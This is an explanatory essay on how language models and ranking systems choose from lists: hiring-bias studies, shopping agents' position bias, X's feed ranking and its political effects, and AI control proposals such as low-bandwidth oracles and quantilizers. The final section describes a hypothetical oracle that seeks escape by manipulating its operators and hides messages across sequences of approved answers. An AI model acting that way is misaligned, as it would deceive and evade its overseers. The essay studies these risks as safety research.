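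The order of the CVs mattered about twice as much as the names. The models chose the first applicant listed 63.5% of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first applicant and one favoured the second. Rozado swapped the names on each pair of CVs but kept the CVs in the same order, so we cannot tell from his data whether order or content decided any particular choice. But each CV was as likely to be listed first as second, so differences in quality cannot explain the overall rate.

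When applicants for an accounting job are equally qualified, it makes almost no difference to the employer which one the model picks, but it matters to the applicants. If many employers use the same model to choose between an equally qualified man and woman, women will get about 57 of every 100 jobs.

### Applicants judged one at a time

Some screening software assesses each applicant separately instead of comparing them. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models this way in Japanese. They converted 60 American CVs to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 men's and 12 women's names in turn, all with the surname Sato. The models scored each version for two jobs, such as doctor and nurse.

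Women's names raised the overall score by 0.162 points on a ten-point scale. The difference was statistically significant for four of the five models, all but Llama 3.3 70B. Women also scored higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture. Women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so the scores evidently did not reflect the country's promotion record.

The researchers first told the models to disregard names and sex completely, but the gap shrank only to 0.137 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. They then removed the names, which eliminated nearly all of the difference. This was bound to happen because the man's and woman's versions were then identical, but a real CV may still reveal an applicant's sex, for instance by mentioning a women's college. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy marker replaced the name, so an employer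 using this method would need to check that the software still assessed everyone.

The direction of bias can also change from one model to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements, they created pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their names were typical of Black or white Americans. Each model judged the applicants separately, answering "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, said yes to white applicants more often, by 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Each of the 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points.

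The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overcorrected the old bias and then brought it closer to neutral. That is plausible, but the study includes only one model from 2023 and did not test this explanation.

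The overall gap can be small even when many decisions depend on a name. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving the gap of 3.01 points. Rozado's models looked almost neutral until they had to compare applicants, so GPT-5.4-mini's good result on single applicants doesn't guarantee that it would choose fairly between two.

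### Models that favour their own writing

Many applicants now use a language model to write their CVs, and the employer may use the same model to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined whether this gives those applicants an advantage. Several models rewrote the opening summaries of 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common, leaving the work history and qualifications unchanged. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one.

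Most of the larger models overwhelmingly chose their own summaries over human-written ones. After adjusting for features of the writing such as length, tone and vocabulary, Xu and colleagues put GPT-4o's bias at 82%. This is the difference between its probability of choosing its own summary, about 91%, and its probability of choosing the human one, about 9%. The models often chose their own summaries even when human judges thought the human version was better.

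Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. They took five applicants and included two CVs for each, one with the original summary and one with a summary written by the model doing the selecting. The model then chose four of the ten CVs for interview. A neutral model would on average choose two of each kind. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each of 24 occupations, with three models, and found that the CVs with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and the car industry.

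If "60% more likely" is a ratio between the two kinds of CV, the model's own versions would take about 2.5 of the four slots and the human versions about 1.5. But Xu and colleagues use the same phrase elsewhere for a gap in percentage points. If it means that here, the imbalance would be larger.

"Self-preference" may be an imprecise name for this bias. When the models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. The shortlisting simulation included only summaries written by people or by the selecting model. An applicant who used a different model might therefore have done just as well, and the main disadvantage may come from writing without AI.

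Xu and colleagues tested two remedies for self-preference on the pairwise choices, but not on the four-slot shortlist. One was to tell the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary. The other was to add two small models with little or no self-preference and take a majority vote.

| Model | Original bias | After the instruction | After the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
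| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote worked better for all three models. But the two small models can outvote the large one, so an employer reduces the bias partly by letting less capable models decide.

### The swap test

An employer can measure the effect of order by showing the model each pair of CVs twice, in opposite orders. Suppose it tests 100 pairs, and the model picks the same person both times in 70 of them. In the other 30, the pick changes with the order, so order rather than content decided them. Suppose also that the model picked whoever came first in 24 of those 30 pairs and whoever came second in the other six.

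| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Choices | Choices of the first person listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person both times | 70 | 140 | 70 |
| First place both times | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Second place both times | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 118 |

Order settled 30 of the 100 pairs, yet the first person listed won only 118 times out of 200, or 59%. If 15 of those 30 pairs had always gone to the first person listed and the other 15 to the second, each place would have won half the time and the average would have shown no bias. Doubling the excess over 50% therefore gives only a minimum for the share of pairs that order settles. Rozado's figure of 63.5% implies that order settled at least 27% of pairs.

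A model can pass this test and still be unfair. A model that always chose the woman would pick the same person in both orders for all 100 pairs, so a tester needs to swap the applicants' names as well as their positions.

Testing every order is impractical for longer lists, since ten CVs can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. A tester could instead shuffle them 50 times and count how often the model places each applicant in the top four. An applicant chosen all 50 times meets the model's criteria regardless of the shuffle, while the selection of an applicant chosen 25 times depends heavily on it.

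The model may still prefer one of the two applicants despite the 30 changed picks. In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) vary the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, to distinguish real ties from weak preferences that the order of the applicants overrides. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

In a simplified version of the argument, a model values applicant A at 5 and applicant B at 5.1, but adds 0.2 to whoever is listed first. Without randomness, the first applicant always wins, just as if the model valued both equally. If a higher temperature shifts the difference between their scores by a random amount of up to 0.4 in either direction, B wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second. B's average across both orders is 62.5%, which reveals a preference that the order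 had hidden.

Yin and colleagues found that the order of CVs hid preferences in several models. For one pair of CVs, the model's choice at zero temperature depended entirely on the order, but at a higher temperature it chose one CV 1.5 times as often as the other. An applicant can therefore lose a job because of the order even when the model rates that applicant higher. The models also tended to choose the first CV when both were strong and the second when both were weaker.

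The order of the applicants also had a much stronger effect than their sex. In comparisons between a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the applicant in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. The researchers had chosen closely matched CVs for which order changed the result, so this figure is not typical of real applicants. They also tested only three small, older models on CVs.

Putting the CVs in random order is a common remedy, but it only randomizes which applicant benefits from a good position. That is a fair lottery if the applicants are tied, which seems acceptable. But if the model slightly prefers one applicant, the other will still win about half the time. Yin and colleagues suggest asking the model repeatedly at a higher temperature, or having a person decide the pairs where its choice depends on the order.

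### Shopping agents and the price of first place

Language models also choose products for people. A shopper who asks an agent for "a good stapler" names only a category, and a website supplies the list and sets its order. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and they shuffled the products' positions.

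All three of the main models tested favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned towards the far left, Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the right. The researchers estimated that a product Claude chose 4.5% of the time at the bottom right would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they read a plain text list instead of a web page.

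Whoever arranges the page can therefore influence the purchase without adding or removing products, but the effect is hard to predict. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one.

Sellers can also influence the model's choice. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of the cases and made no significant difference in most of the others. The largest gain was 23.6 percentage points, for a phone cover.

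In the shopping tests where one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Mistakes became rarer as the price difference grew, which suggests that these models are least reliable when the options are close.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price difference it takes to offset a model's bias. They showed models two matched products, added a sales claim to one, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. They also varied the order of the products to measure how much being listed first was worth. It was worth at most 3.2% of the product's price for the models that responded most to price, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two models that largely ignored price.

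When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose a product described as "our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" every time, and one with "only a few left in stock" 95% of the time. But the sales claim offset a 12.9% higher price, while the stock claim offset only a 1.6% higher one. A test with equal options can therefore show that a detail affects the choice without showing how large a difference between the options would outweigh it.

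### Limits of testing equal applicants

The hiring experiments have the same limitation. Rozado's results show that a woman's name can decide between two similar CVs, but not how much more experience a man would need to win anyway. Researchers could measure this by adapting the pricing method, adding years of experience to the man's CV until the model chose each applicant equally often. Rozado argues that his design resembles the last stage of hiring, when employers often choose between similar finalists. It is less like the first stage, when 500 applicants may vary widely in quality and a slight preference for women's names may affect only those near the cut-off.

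The CVs are also artificial to varying degrees. Language models wrote all of Rozado's. In the Japanese study, Claude converted the CVs, and then Claude and four other models scored them. Xu and colleagues started with real CVs, but the models in their pairwise tests were given only the summaries. This artificiality does not account for the effect of changing only the name on a CV, but that effect may be larger or smaller for real applications.

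Newer models have replaced most of those in the experiments. The newest model in the hiring studies dates from April 2026, and none of the experiments covers the leading models of late 2026. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that race and sex biases can shrink or reverse within a few years, but there is less evidence on whether the effect of order is fading. An employer would have to test the model it uses and test again after each update.

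### People who follow the model's advice

Employers often respond to worries about biased software by having a person make the final choice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how much protection this gives. They analysed 1,526 decisions across 16 occupations, made by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three applicants to interview.

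Four of the five applicants were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, Asian or Hispanic, as their names and club memberships indicated. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included that person. Each remaining decision therefore selected three of the four qualified applicants, two from one group and one from the other. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves. For the moderately biased ones, they used the rates at which three real models had favoured white applicants, or reversed those rates. The severely biased ones recommended only one group.

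The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner. "Favoured white applicants" means a participant chose two white applicants and one other.

| Recommendations | How often the advice favoured white applicants | How often participants favoured white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
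| Severe bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other applicants | 0% | 9% |

People treated the groups about equally when they received no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed it about 90% of the time, and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who considered them poor.

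Some participants took an implicit-association test before choosing, and others took it after. The test, which employers sometimes use in training about unconscious bias, measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, in this case race and social status. Taking it first appeared to increase the selection of applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes, such as Black and Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs, by about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the specific comparisons was. There is also no clear evidence that the test made people less likely to follow the advice, so these results are weak support for relying on training.

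The participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake. Recruiters might be more careful, although participants with hiring experience did not behave noticeably differently. In one respect the conditions favored human review, because participants had about a minute for each qualified applicant and could see all the applicants, including those the software had not recommended.

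A reviewer is unlikely to notice this kind of bias in a single decision. Choosing two white applicants and one Black applicant from four good candidates is reasonable, and so is the reverse. The bias shows only when someone counts many decisions and finds that 90% favor the same group. Human review therefore needs to include regular counts by someone with the authority to stop using the software.

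Employers could also have recruiters choose before they see the software's advice, at least for a sample of vacancies. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose evenly when they had no recommendations, so comparing a recruiter's choices before and after seeing the advice would show how much the software influences them. Those recruiters would need to see some of the applications the software ranked low, not only its top 20.

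## Social media feeds drawn from the accounts a user follows

Unlike an employer who supplies a list of other people's applications, a social media user who follows accounts creates a list for their own benefit. The platform's ranking system selects posts from those accounts and usually adds posts from accounts the user does not follow.

### A thousand posts and time for fifty

If the accounts a user follows publish 1,000 posts a day and the user reads 50, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible selections, or 282 bits of choice. The user has in a sense allowed every one of these selections by following the accounts.

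If 100 of the posts are political attacks and the other 900 are news from friends, the ranking system could fill all 50 places with attacks or show no attacks at all, even though the user follows the same accounts in both cases.

A reverse-chronological feed, which puts the newest post first, allows only one selection at any moment. If the accounts a user follows publish 1,000 posts a day at a steady rate, the latest 50 cover the last 72 minutes. This rule favours accounts that post often. An account that publishes 100 of the 1,000 posts takes about five of the 50 places, while a friend who posts once has a one-in-20 chance of appearing. But the user can predict this, and can unfollow the prolific account or look up the friend.

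The original argument for ranking was that users were missing their friends' posts. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it told users that they followed hundreds or thousands of people and might have missed some of those people's most important posts. The first version was optional. It moved a few posts to the top and showed the rest below in the usual order, so users could still scroll through everything.

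### How X builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has two main feeds. "Following" contains only posts from followed accounts, apart from advertisements, while "For you" also includes posts from other accounts. X (2026) has outlined how it builds "For you". In August it released much more of the code, including the weights it gives to different reactions, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

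The system starts by loading the user's recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. One component fetches recent posts from those accounts. A second searches everyone else's posts by converting the user's history and each post into a string of numbers, then retrieving the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

The system then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from accounts or contain words the user has muted. A model based on Grok, the AI developed by xAI, predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or report each remaining post, among other reactions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to score the post. After some adjustments, it sorts the posts by score, keeps the highest and removes any that break the rules on spam or violence.

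*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to read the August code, reports that the system gathers a few thousand posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The spare 15 allow for posts that fail the final checks. The model makes about 60 predictions for each post.

The table applies four of the August weights to two posts from followed accounts. The predictions are invented.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Points | Political attack | Points |
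|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Viewing time, per second | 0.004 | 5 seconds | 0.02 | 20 seconds | 0.08 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.17 | | 0.35 |

The attack ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. X multiplies the score of a post from an unfollowed account by 0.75, so the same attack from an unfollowed account would score 0.26 and still rank above the photo. But if the user and the friend follow each other, X raises the weight for replies from 5 to 20. The photo then scores 0.32, ahead of the attack from an unfollowed account but behind the attack from a followed one.

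Following an account helps its posts but doesn't guarantee that they appear. A followed account's original posts are exempt from the 25% discount applied to strangers' posts, and they go through 26 fewer visibility checks. Its replies and reposts still get the discount. If the account posts several times, the second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, which stops one account from filling the feed.

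In "For you", the platform also helps set the list of candidates. It searches the whole site for posts, and the accounts the user follows are one factor in each post's score.

### Published weights and predictable feeds

With the published weights, outsiders can work through examples like this one, but users cannot predict their feeds. A learned model estimates the probabilities, such as the chance that a user will reply to a particular post, and nobody can calculate them by hand. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs exactly the code it published.

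The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms often adjust the weights too, and that Twitter had already updated the ones it published in 2023. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another AI-assisted reading of the code, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it. X had not explained how much influence these predictions would have.

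### What has happened to "Following"

X's "Following" feed used to give users control of both the list of accounts and the rule for selecting posts from them. In November 2025, Musk announced that Grok would rank this feed too, though users could still choose chronological order, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X*.

That choice soon became harder to find. PiunikaWeb (2026) tested several accounts in February and found that anyone could sort "Following" by "Most recent" on the website, but only paid Premium subscribers could do so in the phone apps. PiunikaWeb (2025) had reported in December that the website switched back to "For you" each time a user refreshed the page. According to an X help page online in June 2026, users return to the feed they last had open, so X may have fixed this.

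If the February tests still hold, a non-paying user of the phone app controls which accounts can appear in "Following" but not the order of their posts. One workaround, which came from Grok, is to create a separate list, add every followed account to it and pin the list, though this would be tedious for someone who follows 300 accounts.

### More partisan posts

Milli and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts that Twitter's ranked feed showed each user with those the same user would have seen in chronological order. Posts in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random post from the ranked feed would be more partisan than a random post from the chronological feed about 57% of the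 time.

The difference between two posts is modest, but it applies to every session. The study measured what users saw and how they felt about it, but measuring whether such a feed changes political opinions takes longer.

### Switching the ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run without X's involvement in the summer of 2023, when "Following" was still chronological. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off.

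| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed | Effect of switching on, in points | Effect of switching off, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues among the user's policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
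| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off was. The group that switched off was three times as large, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the difference. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. The shift in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

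Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The largest political change was in posts from news organisations, which fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The reduction in ordinary news may have affected opinions as much as the extra conservative posts did, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

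Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the ranking already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, six years before Musk bought the company. His preferences therefore may not fully explain the conservative tilt.

### Why the Meta study found so little

The best-known earlier experiment, published in *Science* in 2023, took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

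Many people took the Meta study as evidence that ranking has little political effect. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. The Meta study only switched the ranking off, and doing that changed nothing on X either. A ranked feed may have an early, lasting effect that removing the ranking years later would not reverse.

The two studies also measured somewhat different things. The Meta study focused on attitudes such as polarisation, which rarely change much in a few months, and the X experiment found no effect on polarisation either. The opinions that did change on X were about current events, where people may be easier to persuade. The platforms differ too, since X attracts people who want to read about politics.

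The 2020 experiment could therefore have missed an effect of Facebook's ranking on people's politics, though none of this proves that there was one. A fair test would need people who had never used the ranked feed, and they would be hard to find on Facebook.

The comparison on X also has a weakness, because the 24% who had been on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, "For you". They were older and better educated, and they used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues found that adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off. But people who seek out a chronological feed may also react differently to a ranked one in ways the survey did not measure.

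### When the selection changes the list

People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists (last row of the table). This may explain why the effect lasts, since someone who later returned to the chronological feed would still see posts from those accounts.

Gauthier and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from both groups' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher for users who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed, an increase of 60%, which implies a rise from about 15% of the feed to 24%. The groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. The figures come from the minority of users who installed the extension, so the true increase could plausibly be between 2.6 and 15.5 points.

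A few new accounts can have an effect this large because some accounts post far more than others. Suppose a user follows 300 accounts that publish 1,000 posts a day, then adds ten activists who each post 20 times a day. The activists are 3% of the accounts but supply 17% of the posts. In a chronological feed, their posts would fill about eight of the 50 places.

A ranking system can influence the next list it chooses from, because it selects which unfamiliar accounts a user comes across, whereas the governor in the appointment cases cannot add names to the next shortlist for prosecutor. The user still decides whether to follow an account, and may be glad to have found it, but the system has chosen the options, which is the power over alternatives that Schattschneider described.

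Because ranking can affect whom users follow, choosing the accounts does not put them fully in charge. Someone who joined X last year and has used "For you" since then may have found most of the accounts they follow through it. If they now switch to "Following" and sort by date, they control the selection rule, but their list still partly reflects the "For you" ranking.

Deactivation experiments fit this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people who left Facebook became less polarised. Leaving removes both the followed accounts and the ranking, whereas a chronological feed removes only the ranking.

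### Does time spent show approval?

One reply from platforms is that nobody could read everything. X's *Our approach to recommendations* describes choosing from more than 500 million posts a day. Even the 1,000 posts from followed accounts would take nearly three hours to read at ten seconds each. Some rule therefore has to leave out most posts, but this doesn't settle which rule to use or who should choose it.

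People do use ranked feeds more, and the other reply is that this suggests they like them. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 82% of those who switched to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological one. In the Meta study, removing the ranking reduced use.

The platforms' claim that ranking selects posts users want is doubtful for political posts. Milli and colleagues showed users posts and asked whether they wanted to see more like each one. Overall, users rated posts from the ranked feed slightly higher than those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, which supports the platforms. But they rated the ranked feed's political posts lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random political post from the ranked feed would be rated higher than one from the chronological feed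 about 45% of the time.

Replies may account for some of this gap. X's formula adds the same points for a predicted reply whether the user is likely to praise the post or object to it. A post claiming that vaccines are poison therefore gains points in a nurse's feed if the nurse is likely to reply with a correction.

According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, then compared the posts in each user's two feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach "For you" than posts that agreed with them. Bernstein says platforms misread angry reactions as a desire for similar posts.

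However, people may want to see posts that conflict with their values. A socialist, for example, may want to know what conservatives are saying. Milli and colleagues' evidence is more direct because they asked people what they wanted to see.

Ranking systems take some account of dislike. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight that Twitter's 2023 formula gave to negative feedback, because users could improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. But users have to see a post first and then take the trouble to mark it, and a nurse who writes a correction may never think of pressing "not interested".

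The popularity of "For you" is weak evidence that users approve of it, because it was the default. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 76% of users were on it before the experiment. The experiment found no significant effect on well-being from switching in either direction, so it doesn't support the claim that ranked feeds make people miserable.

### The EU's option without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling roughly means automated processing of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests and behaviour. Platforms must also explain the main criteria their recommendation systems use.

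A 2024 version of X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations* says that users can see posts "that are not personalized" by selecting "Following". This was a simple way to comply while that feed was chronological. But if Grok now orders the posts by how likely each user is to react, the feed probably involves profiling, and X would have to rely on the "Most recent" setting instead. It would then matter whether Europeans who do not pay can still find that setting in the apps.

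The law does not guarantee a chronological feed. A platform could order posts by total likes, which involves no profiling of the reader but gives the reader no more say in the rule than before. The option also doesn't remove accounts that the ranked feed has already led someone to follow, so it is likely to make the most difference to people who choose it when they first join.

### Letting users choose the rule

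Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, goes further by letting outside developers build feeds and users choose among them. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces one such feed, MySky, which Renée DiResta and Jonathan Stray launched in September. Users can see how MySky ranks posts and change the ranking, and it works with any Bluesky account.

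X has experimented with similar controls. In one prototype, Grok turns a user's written description of what they want into sliders that set the share of topics such as science, gaming and sports. But Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said it was unclear whether people could express their preferences through such settings, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026).

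Bier has a point, because a topic slider leaves most of the selection to the machine. Suppose a user sets politics to 10% of a 50-post feed, and 100 of the day's 1,000 posts are political. The slider sets the number of political posts at five, but there are about 75 million ways to choose them. They could all be attacks or all careful reporting. A control for tone would help more, and so would a preview that showed the same day's posts under two settings.

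Experiments have shown that a control for tone could affect how people feel about the other party. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's "For you" feeds. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Social Media Today quotes a description of this as "a large change", which seems generous, though ten days is a short time.

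Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect on hostility between parties, perhaps because switching feeds changes many things at once, including the amount of news and entertainment. Piccardi's team changed only the position of one kind of post, so their experiment is better evidence that order alone can matter. It did not give users control, however, because the researchers chose the new order.

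Other researchers have tried ranking posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues tested a feed ordered by users' stated preferences and found that it contained less anger and hostility, though it may also have shown people more posts from their own side. Epstein and Bernstein's team built a browser extension that reorders feeds according to the user's stated values, and Epstein warns that it too could echo people's existing tastes. A user who chooses such a feed has at least chosen to have those tastes reflected, and can change the setting if the feed becomes dull.

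Most people never change a default, so even good controls may go unused by most of the people they would help. A platform could instead ask new users to choose a selection rule when they sign up, before a ranked feed has influenced whom they follow.

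## AI systems confined to a set of permitted answers or actions

Some AI safety researchers have proposed restricting an AI system to a list of permitted options, to limit the damage that a capable and possibly hostile system could do. They argue that people don't need to trust the selector if they have judged every option acceptable in advance. Social media users, by contrast, follow accounts because they want to read them, and few think of the list as protection against the software that picks from it.

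### An oracle that picks from a list

An AI oracle can affect the world only by answering questions. This may not confine it enough, because an answer can mislead or manipulate whoever reads it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward from escaping, and can produce at least one answer that would eventually lead people to release it. Such an oracle would give that answer if it were free to write anything.

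A "low-bandwidth oracle" can only pick from a list of allowable answers. At the extreme, the list contains just "yes" and "no". In another example, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. The operators wait a week and then reward the oracle according to how its pick ranked, from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst.

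The argument for safety is that a single answer can't do more harm than the most harmful answer on the list, whatever the oracle's goal and however it chooses.

People can rely on this only if they have examined the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing everything shorter, which makes *L* a category list. A person can read every message that a 5-bit limit allows, but a 50-character limit allows far too many to read, so safety then depends on the estimate being right.

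An approved answer can also change the outcome it predicts. If investors rush to buy whichever shares the oracle names, the oracle can make an unlikely winner likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the oracle then determines the outcome more than it describes it.

### Approved answers in unapproved sequences

Suppose people ask an oracle 20 questions and allow ten answers to each. They have at most 200 answers to approve, but the oracle can give 10²⁰ sequences of answers. Each answer involves about 3.3 bits of choice, and the whole sequence about 66. Reading every sequence at one per second would take about three trillion years, so the people who approved the answers cannot have approved each sequence.

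Harmful sequences may be extremely rare, but this reduces the risk only if the oracle isn't selecting for them. If one in a trillion of 10^20 possible sequences would do serious harm, there are 100 million harmful ones. An oracle that answered at random would almost certainly miss them all, but one selecting for harm could choose any of them.

A series of permitted answers can do harm even if the system has no plan to cause it. For example, a system that advises on a patient's dose might be allowed to answer only "lower it by 10%", "keep it" or "raise it by 10%". A doctor might accept any of these on a given day, but 20 increases in a row would multiply the dose by about 6.7.

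Several answers can also combine to carry a message that no single answer does. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer, when people trust messages of only 5 bits. Two oracles could each supply half the answer, but the combined answer may be dangerous even if each half is safe (in their notation, a safe *L* does not imply a safe *L* × *L*).

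One proposal is to reward an oracle only for its next answer, so that it gains nothing by preparing for later ones, and to have operators check each answer and settle the reward before they ask another question. This removes the motive to plan across several answers, but only where people can check the first half of an answer before they see the second. A system rewarded for how a patient feels tomorrow might still recommend a higher dose every day. A limit on the total dose would prevent that, but a list of approved answers doesn't contain such a limit, because the limit applies to a sequence of answers rather than to any single one.

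### Drawing from the best of what people would do

A plain list doesn't distinguish between the common and very strange choices on it. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" does, by starting with a base distribution that gives each action the probability that a person would take it. The system ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, then draws at random from the best fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. At *q* = 1 it imitates people, and as *q* approaches zero it comes to choose the top-ranked action every time.

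Always taking the top-ranked action is risky because the goal may leave something out. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, describes a hypothetical AI with the goal of curing cancer that reduces cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. People would hardly ever do this, so the base distribution gives it very little probability, however well it scores.

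The protection can be stated exactly. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that a person takes action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer does. Actions below the cut-off get zero. The actions above it had a total probability of *q*, so dividing each by *q* makes them add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the cost that the goal leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

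Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the human's. If the human's expected cost is 0.001 and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer's is at most 0.1.

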